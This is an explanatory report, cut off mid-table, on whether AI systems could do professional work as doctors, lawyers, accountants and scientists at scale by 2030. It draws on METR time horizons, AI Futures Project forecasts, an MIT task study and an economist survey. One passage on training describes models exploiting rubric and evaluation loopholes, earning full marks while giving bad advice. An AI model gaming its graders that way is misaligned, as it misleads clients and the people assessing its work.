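# Could AI systems trained to professional level as scientists, doctors, lawyers and accountants be deployed at scale by around 2030?

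## What it would mean for AI to work as a professional by 2030

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then write, calculate, answer questions and operate software in many fields. Medicine, law, accounting and science are obvious places to try them because so much of the work is reading, reasoning and writing, and because professionals in these fields are expensive to employ and take years to train. The question is whether AI could do these professionals' work by about 2030, and whether it would then do that work on a large scale.

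Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading AI systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. The same systems still failed at some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. The report concluded that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

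### Three separate claims

AI could be able to do professional work without being widely used for it, and it could be widely used without changing human employment. Discussions of the subject often treat ability, use and effect on employment as one claim. The yearly audit of a company illustrates how they differ.

In an audit, an outside accounting firm obtains a company's ledgers, works out where a mistake would matter most, confirms the bank balances, tests a sample of invoices, attends a stock count, questions the directors' estimates and records the work in a file. A partner then signs an opinion on the accounts. Suppose the whole audit takes 1,000 hours of staff time.

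If a model in 2029 can produce that file, apart from the stock count, and a regulator's inspector would accept it, then AI can do the work. Firms still may not use it, because the client may refuse to let its ledgers into the system, the firm's insurer may decline to cover the result, or the partners may prefer to wait a few years and see what happens to their competitors.

Suppose instead that the firm adopts the model and uses it for 200 of the 1,000 hours of work in each audit. Its twenty audits then take 16,000 hours of staff time instead of 20,000. If lower fees bring in five more clients, the staff are back to 20,000 hours and nobody has lost a job. The firm could also keep its twenty clients and spend the spare 4,000 hours checking every invoice instead of a sample. It needs fewer people only if it finds neither new clients nor a use for deeper testing, and even then it may just hire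 fewer trainees. The same use of the model could therefore lead to quite different outcomes for accountants.

Later stages can also come before earlier ones. A firm might cut its trainee intake because it expects to use AI tools it has not yet bought. AI might also be widely used before it is very capable, for example if staff use it every day for drafts but have to rewrite most of them because they are so poor.

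Economists face the same problem when they measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split each of 19,281 tasks from an American database of occupations into smaller pieces. Preparing a tax return, for instance, involves gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission. Language models from three AI companies rated every piece on how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete it alone to a professional standard, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgment. The exposure score is the average of the three ratings.

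These scores are models' ratings of work, which are weaker evidence than observing the work itself, although they correlate strongly with the adoption rates that workers report. Dominski and colleagues describe exposure as a measure of capability and leave adoption and displacement as open questions. Their results support this caution. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, American occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall relative to the rest, though the number of young workers in them fell.

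### Four levels of ability

"AI can do the work" can refer to at least four levels of ability. The lowest is passing the qualifying exam.

The next step is for AI to do tasks that a professional checks. A task is one part of a job, such as summarising a patient's record or finding the cases on a point of contract law, and the AI is usually given the information it needs. The professional decides what to ask for, reads the result and handles the rest of the job.

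Completing a whole commissioned assignment to an accepted standard is a much bigger step. It requires finding the relevant facts, noticing what is missing and delivering a finished product, such as a tax return or a contract ready for signature. "Professional level" here means the ability to produce work that a client, employer or regulator would accept from a qualified practitioner without redoing it.

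The highest level is holding a post with clients and responsibility. A family doctor or an audit partner maintains relationships over years, decides which problems need attention without being asked, and is accountable for mistakes. Developers can train AI systems to have the necessary ability, but only legislators and licensing bodies can grant the legal standing that such a post also requires.

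In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam and scored above the pass mark on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. These results showed that textbook knowledge would not be the obstacle, but they showed little else about whether AI could work as a professional.

Exam questions present the facts already sorted. A medical question typically gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results in a paragraph, then offers a handful of answers, one of which is right. A real patient may leave out the important symptom, and there may be no right answer. People can also pass an exam with many wrong answers, but an accountant who got a quarter of her clients' tax returns wrong would soon lose clients.

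Exams are also a useful signal about human candidates only because of the other requirements those candidates must meet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, an American doctor spends four years in medical school after a bachelor's degree and then three to nine years in residency, which is paid practice under supervision in a hospital or clinic. A licence requires the degree, the residency and the exams, so the exams can be limited to knowledge because clinical training tests the rest. A model that passes the same exams hasn't done this supervised practice, so its score is much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a ward.

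Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on pre-release tests often seems to overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out the complexity of real work. Researchers have since responded with tests built on real assignments, which are better evidence of professional level than any exam.

### How developers train a model for professional work

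Training starts with a stage called pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A language model learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the training algorithm adjusts the connections slightly whenever the prediction is off. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because the text includes textbooks, court judgments and scientific papers, the resulting "base model" has absorbed a lot of professional knowledge. However, it uses that knowledge to continue a piece of text plausibly, which is different from giving advice.

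Developers then train the model further on narrower material. They may begin with worked examples, such as a large set of X-ray images paired with radiologists' reports. The larger gains in recent years have come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A memo on a tax dispute has no answer key, so developers pay practising professionals to write realistic tasks and a list of grading criteria, called a rubric, for each one.

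A made-up example shows the mechanics. A lawyer writes a task about a tenant who wants to leave a shop lease early, and a rubric worth ten points:

- identifies the clause that allows early exit (3)
- gives the correct deadline for notice (3)
- warns that unpaid rent could defeat the right to leave (2)
- recommends a next step (1)
- cites no case that does not exist (1)

The model writes four answers, and a grader, often another model, gives them 8, 5, 4 and 7 points. The average is 6, so the answers differ from it by +2, −1, −2 and +1. One common method then adjusts the model to make the kind of reasoning behind the above-average answers more likely and the kind behind the others less likely, in proportion to those differences. Over a great many tasks, this moves the model from writing plausible legal prose towards writing what an experienced lawyer would mark highly.

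The weak point is the rubric, which covers only what its writer thought of. An answer can earn every point and still be bad advice, and a model trained this way will increasingly give such answers if they score well. Bengio and colleagues report that models are exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Models can exploit a rubric used as a training target in the same way.

Grading single documents also does little to teach a model to carry out an assignment from beginning to end, so developers build simulated workplaces. One might contain accounting software with the books of an invented company, a mailbox, simulated colleagues who answer questions, and a folder of contracts, two of which contradict each other. The model works there as an agent, meaning that it takes many steps by itself, such as opening files, running calculations, sending messages and revising its plan. At the end,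 a program or a grader checks the results, such as whether the books balance and whether the query about a missing invoice went to the right person. The score feeds back into training as before. This practice addresses the long-workflow errors mentioned above, because a run scores higher if the model notices and repairs its own mistakes.

The last step turns the model into a working system. Developers connect it to search, databases and office software, and add programs, known as scaffolding, that help it plan and act on other systems. A firm that buys the system can link it to its own documents. When an accountant asks about a client, the system searches the firm's files, finds last year's audit and the relevant page of the firm's manual, and gives them to the model with the question. This doesn't change the model, so the firm can switch to a better one later and keep the rest of the system.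 Performance also depends on how much computing power the system can use for each job. Current models do better on hard problems when they first write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, but this makes inference, the running of a trained model, more expensive.

### Why copying differs from educating people

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of physician and surgeon jobs in the United States to grow by 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, from 862,800 to 894,100. It projects about 22,100 openings a year, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. Whoever fills one of these openings will have started medical school seven to thirteen years earlier, and each new doctor has to learn in residency what previous doctors learned in theirs.

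A model needs to be trained only once. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer can then run as many copies at once as its chips allow. If a new version reads scans better, every hospital that uses it can have the improvement on the same day. Developers can also give smaller, cheaper models much of the same ability by training them on the large model's outputs, a method called distillation. Human professionals, by contrast, must each be trained individually. This difference is the main reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could go from doing very little professional work to doing a great deal within a few years.

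Copying has drawbacks too. A model that misreads a tax rule repeats the mistake wherever the same facts come up, whereas a human accountant's mistake harms only her own clients. A second copy brought in to check the first may well make the same mistake. Each running copy also uses chips and electricity, so supply is still limited, but by investment rather than medical school places.

### How much work would count as deployment at scale

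This report treats AI as widely used in a profession when it does at least a tenth of the profession's work in a large economy, measured in the hours a qualified person would have needed, and people check the results without redoing them. Without a numerical threshold, any pilot project could pass for success. A memo that would have taken a lawyer five hours counts as five hours of AI work if she checks it in thirty minutes and sends it out, and as none if she has to rewrite it. The threshold of a tenth is a convention. It is far more than trials and enthusiasts could add up to, and it still leaves most of the profession's work to people.

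The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly averages from its household survey of how many people work in each occupation. Converting these counts into hours requires the average working week and the share of jobholders who are at work in a given week. In 2025, according to the Bureau, those at work in management, professional and related occupations averaged 39.6 hours a week, and 68.6 million of them were at work in an average week. The Bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* implies that 71.3 million people held jobs in that group, so about 96 per cent were at work in an average week and the others were on holiday, ill or otherwise away. Over 52 weeks, this gives roughly 1,980 hours per person per year.

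| Profession, United States, 2025 | People employed | Hours worked in a year | A tenth of those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 1,046,000 | 2.07 billion | 207 million |
| Lawyers | 1,146,000 | 2.27 billion | 227 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,766,000 | 3.50 billion | 350 million |
| Scientists | 1,208,000 | 2.39 billion | 239 million |
| All four | 5,166,000 | 10.23 billion | 1.02 billion |

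A tenth of the four professions' work is therefore about a billion hours a year, the full-time work of some 517,000 people. Spread evenly, that is four hours a week for each practitioner. In practice it would be uneven. AI could reach the threshold in accounting, for example, by taking over a large part of bookkeeping and tax returns while doing almost none of the work done in boardrooms.

The figures are rough. The table probably understates doctors' hours, because many doctors work longer weeks than the average for the whole group. The row for scientists covers the official category of life, physical and social science, except for about 650,000 technicians, research assistants and safety specialists. It still includes psychologists, town planners and other social scientists, and would fall to about 870,000 without them. It also excludes the many university researchers whom the survey lists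 as teachers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profiles, which count jobs, also give lower totals. The physicians' profile lists 862,800 jobs, compared with 1,046,000 physicians in the table. For 2024, *Accountants and Auditors* lists 1,579,800 jobs and *Lawyers* lists 864,800, which would reduce a tenth of lawyers' hours to about 171 million. These lower totals don't change the order of magnitude.

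It will be harder to tell when a profession has reached that threshold. As Dominski and colleagues point out, most representative labour statistics do not record whether a worker uses AI, let alone how many hours of work the AI does. Anyone judging this in 2030 will have to combine surveys, company records and data on the use of AI products.

Forecasters fall roughly into three camps. The most confident expect AI to match professionals before 2030, some of them well before, because the length of the tasks that models can complete has been growing quickly. Others agree that AI will probably have the ability by 2030 but expect its effects to be gradual, because organisations, customers and regulators take years to change how they work. Sceptics think deployment at scale will take much longer, because producing work that nobody has to redo, and getting permission to use AI for it, are both harder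 than test results suggest.

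## The view that AI will match professionals before 2030

The most confident forecasters reason from progress in AI research and say little about medicine or law. The length of the tasks that models can complete is growing exponentially, and AI now helps to build its successors, which should speed up that growth. The forecasters conclude that within a few years some company will have a system that matches the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. Diagnosing an illness, drafting a contract and designing an experiment are all cognitive work, so the same system could do them without being developed separately for each profession.

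Matching the best experts is a higher standard than professional level, which ordinary qualified practitioners meet. AI could reach professional level in accounting well before it matched the best accountants. These forecasters could therefore be several years too early about the best experts and still be right that AI will reach professional level by 2030.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

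Much of the evidence for exponential growth comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its researchers Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure because they thought it was unclear what ordinary test scores meant in the real world. They took tasks, largely in software, from two existing collections, added 66 shorter ones, and timed people with relevant expertise doing them. They then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to the results to estimate each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time.

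Suppose a hypothetical model completes 97 per cent of the tasks that take a person fifteen minutes, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its time horizon is eight hours, the length of task it completes half the time. If the required success rate were 80 per cent instead, its horizon would be only two hours. These figures refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much sooner.

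In March 2025 the best models had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold under METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months.

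The faster pace was already visible at the start of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of figures METR had just published, also found roughly tenfold yearly growth. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing, because they could then no longer increase that spending much faster than their overall budgets. METR's November figures do not yet show this slowdown.

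### Extending the trend to 2030

There are 49 months between late November 2026 and the end of 2030, enough for about 13.6 doublings at METR's latest rate. The horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 335,000 hours, or 168 working years of 2,000 hours each. At the older rate, it would double only seven times and reach 3,456 hours, or 1.7 working years. The table adds two rates in between and gives the date when the horizon would pass 1,000 hours, the size of the company audit described earlier.

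| Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2030 | Horizon at end of 2030 | Horizon passes 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13.6 | 168 working years | June 2028 |
| 4 months | 12.3 | 66 working years | August 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 10.9 | 26 working years | November 2028 |
| 7 months | 7 | 1.7 working years | December 2029 |

The highest and lowest projections for 2030 differ by a factor of about a hundred. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 4 months cuts the projected task length from 168 years to 66, and nobody can measure a doubling time that precisely. The projection therefore mostly reflects the rate the forecaster chose. It is also hard to interpret, because nobody has timed people on tasks that long.

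The starting point is also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an error range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released early in 2026. At the current pace, AI would take about thirteen months to progress from the lower figure to the higher one.

The last column is much steadier. Even at the slower historical rate, the horizon passes 1,000 hours before 2030, so the confident view doesn't depend on the recent acceleration. But a 1,000-hour horizon would give AI only even odds of completing the audit successfully, and no accounting firm could work with a system that got half its audits wrong. If the 80 per cent horizon were a quarter of the 50 per cent one, as in the invented example, it would pass 1,000 hours two doublings later. That is seven months at the fast rate and fourteen at the slow one, which would move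 the slow case to early 2031. All of this assumes that auditing is like the software tasks on which METR measured the trend.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The confident forecasters expect growth to accelerate because AI does a rising share of the work to improve AI. The most influential evidence on this point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined results from unreleased models and interviewed staff.

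They relied mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and thought the overall speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

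Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't progress twelve times as fast when each employee does. Researchers still have to wait for experiments and share a limited supply of chips.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the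 acceleration. Naam notes that they leave open how much came from AI.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, got less dramatic results on a similar measure. The company found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, even though many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

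A small experiment gives more direct evidence of the gains from better models. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with a measurable result, so it can't show how much faster a whole laboratory works. Together with the companies' data, it is good evidence that AI is speeding up parts of AI research. The claim that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress comes from one company and rests on evidence that the public cannot see.

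### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned these ideas into dated forecasts. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of its milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so unlike the first it would cover doctors, lawyers and accountants.

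The group models AI progress as a feedback loop. More computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which takes over more of the coding and then more of the research, which speeds up improvements in algorithms. To estimate dates, the forecasters have to decide how capable an Automated Coder must be. They first used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one, at an 80 per cent success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

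By August the group had added two other measures. One was revenue. The forecasters extended the relation between a leading company's AI capabilities and its sales, then guessed what its sales would be when it reached the milestone. The other measure, which they preferred, was how much AI speeds up programmers.

Kokotajlo's central guesses in August show how the speed-up method works. He thought AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected this gain to double every five months and put the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. But a METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR believed its selection of participants had biased the result downwards. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

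### Four revisions in a year

The group has changed its dates repeatedly, and at the end of December 2025 it moved them later. Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario and that his own forecast was now around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In the new model, superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2034.

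In the first quarter of 2026, the forecast dates moved back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI became about a year and a half earlier. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the two men expected, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasts changed little in August.

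The forecasts changed most sharply on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update used a new milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 per cent chance of reaching it before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it likely in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

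They start from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. When the group kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

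The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several start from Anthropic's data. If METR has overestimated the role of AI at that one company, most of the dates are too early. A model that gave the latest observation a 4 per cent chance may also still have faults after refitting, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it had failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who largely shares their outlook, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

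Such forecasts have a mixed record, with errors in both directions. Early in 2026, the group estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August, its estimate had risen to 70 to 90 per cent. It now thinks AI's effect on research speed is five months ahead of the scenario.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made the opposite mistake. Early in 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the longest would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about twelve hours, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But in November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although it had changed the set of tasks in the meantime. People who follow these trends closely have predicted test results a year ahead fairly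 well, but forecasts of when AI will replace whole groups of workers have shifted by years within months.

### From software to the professions

Even if AI takes over programming by 2028, it may not be able to practise law, because legal work is harder to check. A computer can score a program immediately, but a lawyer's advice to settle a dispute may seem wise for a year before turning out badly, or the client may never learn what would have happened without settling.

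Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined several measures of AI progress and found a recent acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

METR's November tests supported the same conclusion. The researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out, much as an auditor decides where a company's accounts are most likely to be wrong.

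Lee points out that test tasks are also tidier than office work, because someone has already defined the problem and the standard of success. The gap can be wide even within AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common habit of reading METR's software results as a forecast for knowledge workers in general.

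Defenders of the confident view have two good replies. First, developers already train models with rubrics, so progress outside software does not depend on automatic checking. Second, if AI can do AI research, thousands of automated researchers could look for better ways to teach judgment, and they might solve in months a problem that would have taken people a decade.

The second reply matters most, and it is stronger for some kinds of professional work than for others. More researchers can improve training methods quickly, but they must still wait five years to learn a patient's five-year outcome. If good judgment depends mainly on general reasoning, a system that matches the best AI researchers should learn to do other professional work soon afterwards. If it depends on long experience of particular patients, clients and courts, developers will need data from practice, which hospitals and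 law firms hold and accumulate slowly. On present evidence, the easily checked parts of professional work, such as computing a tax bill or reconciling accounts, are much more likely to follow the software trend than decisions whose quality becomes clear only years later.

### Forecasts by company leaders

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said it would fully automate most of the computer-based tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027.

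Suleyman may have meant only that AI will be able to do these tasks by the summer of 2027, which tests on realistic assignments could largely settle by then. METR's results on judgment make even that doubtful for the harder parts of legal and accounting work. If he meant that firms will have handed the tasks over, AI would have to be doing most of the work of two professions by that date, several times the tenth that this report counts as deployment at scale.

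Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In another essay, published on 12 September 2026, he asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. If the industry did slow down, Amodei's jobs forecast would be less likely to come true by May 2030.

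Both men run businesses that gain if customers and investors believe that AI will soon do professional work. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when it invited METR to examine its research. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything they say, because a warning of mass unemployment invites regulation and a call to slow down could reduce the company's sales. Company leaders also see unreleased models months before anyone else. That gives them an advantage in judging what AI will be able to do next year, but much less of one in predicting how quickly a law firm will change the way it works or whether an accounting firm will stop hiring trainees.

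## The view that capability arrives by 2030 but change stays gradual

A second camp agrees that AI will probably be able to do most written professional tasks by about 2030 but expects the economy to change much more slowly. If models improve a little at every kind of task each year, workers and firms have time to adjust. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supports the claim of steady improvement, and a survey of economists gives the reasons to expect slow economic change.

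### How MIT FutureTech tested AI on ordinary work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. The researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, began with 18,786 tasks from a US government database and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 where AI could save at least a tenth of the time. They then used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into realistic cases of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed. Five models from a pool of 41, dating from June 2023 to August 2025, answered each case in up to 700 words.

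The researchers recruited the raters through the survey platform Prolific. All lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and nobody told them that AI had written the answers. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A 1 meant starting from scratch, and a 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing. A 7 barely met the requirements, but the manager could use it unchanged. An 8 matched the average worker, and a 9 was better. Counting 7 and above as success comes close to the definition of professional level, but it applies only to single tasks. Also, a lawyer with six months' experience may accept work that a partner would send back.

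Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 per cent at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. Law had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families, at 49.8 per cent. Life, physical and social science reached 54.8 per cent, business and financial operations (which includes accountants) 55.6 per cent, and healthcare practitioners 64.9 per cent. The healthcare figure covers only written work, not examining patients. The legal figure is based on only 600 ratings, so law could easily rank higher in a larger sample.

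### Rising tides and crashing waves

Mertens and colleagues also asked how success depends on the length of a task. They fitted this formula to the ratings, with time in minutes:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

For a 90-minute task, the logarithm is 1.95, so x is 0.49 and the probability of success is 62 per cent. For an eight-hour task, or 480 minutes, the logarithm is 2.68, x is 0.30 and the probability is 57 per cent. The second task is more than five times as long, yet the success rate is only five points lower. (The time has to be in minutes because the formula then gives 60 per cent for the median task of two and three-quarter hours, which matches the overall average. Hours would give 71 per cent.)

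Success rates fall much faster with task length in METR's time-horizon data. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original results, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep as the MIT slope. With METR's slope, a model that completed 62 per cent of 90-minute tasks would complete only 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 26 per cent of forty-hour ones. With the MIT slope, it would still complete 53 per cent of the forty-hour tasks.

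The two slopes would affect workers differently. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, AI fails at nearly all long tasks until a better model arrives, and then succeeds at many of them within a short time. A law firm might find AI useless for week-long tasks one year and good at them soon afterwards. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the slope is shallow, each new model does somewhat better on tasks of all lengths, which they call a rising tide. Their data fit the rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to just over 70 per cent, and success rates at other lengths improved at a similar pace.

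Comparing doubling times hides this difference. In the MIT data, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. But when the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 50 per cent. The same models never reached 80 per cent success on tasks longer than about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

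The MIT researchers think the slopes differ mainly because METR used software and research tasks with fairly definite answers, while their own tasks were open-ended. The design of the MIT study may also have flattened its curve. Even when a task would take a person several days, the study gave it to the model as a short case with the facts supplied, and limited the answer to about a page and a half. That format can't test whether a model can keep a case file consistent for three weeks, or discover in the second week that a client left something out. The MIT results are therefore good evidence about drafting and advising on known facts, but METR's steeper curve may be the better guide to whole assignments.

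### Projecting the success rate to 2030

The failure rate in the MIT data halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If it was 30 per cent at the end of September 2025 and halves every two and a half years, it will fall to 15 per cent in spring 2028 and about 7 per cent by the end of 2030. Mertens and colleagues project the whole curve forward and get success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030 for most tasks, or 85 to 96 per cent if the work has to match an average worker's.

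At a failure rate of 7 per cent, about one answer in fourteen would need editing or worse, and a professional would have to check them all because nobody would know in advance which one. If an assignment consists of ten such tasks and the failures are independent, AI would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time. Even so, checking fourteen memos and correcting one takes far less time than writing fourteen. Success rates like these would be high enough for AI to do a tenth of a profession's work, provided that firms could supply the facts as neatly as the researchers did.

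That is a demanding condition because, according to Mertens and colleagues, gathering the information may be difficult, costly or legally restricted in practice. They also say that they measured AI's ability to do the tasks, not its use. At the start, they excluded more than a third of the tasks in the database because AI seemed unlikely to save much time on them.

The projection assumes that the pace of 2024 and 2025 continues. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep expanding and improvements in algorithms may slow. But the newest model in their study was released in August 2025, and METR has since reported faster progress on software. If progress on written professional work has sped up too, their upper bound is too low.

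### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked what such progress would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. It asked participants to consider three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

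- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in areas such as solar cells.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all paralegals and freelance programmers, and does years of research in months or days.

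An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, whether or not anyone was using it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving the slow scenario 45 per cent and the rapid one 12.6 per cent.

The economists then forecast growth and labour-force participation, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They made one set of forecasts based on their overall expectations and another assuming rapid progress.

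| Median economist's forecast | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

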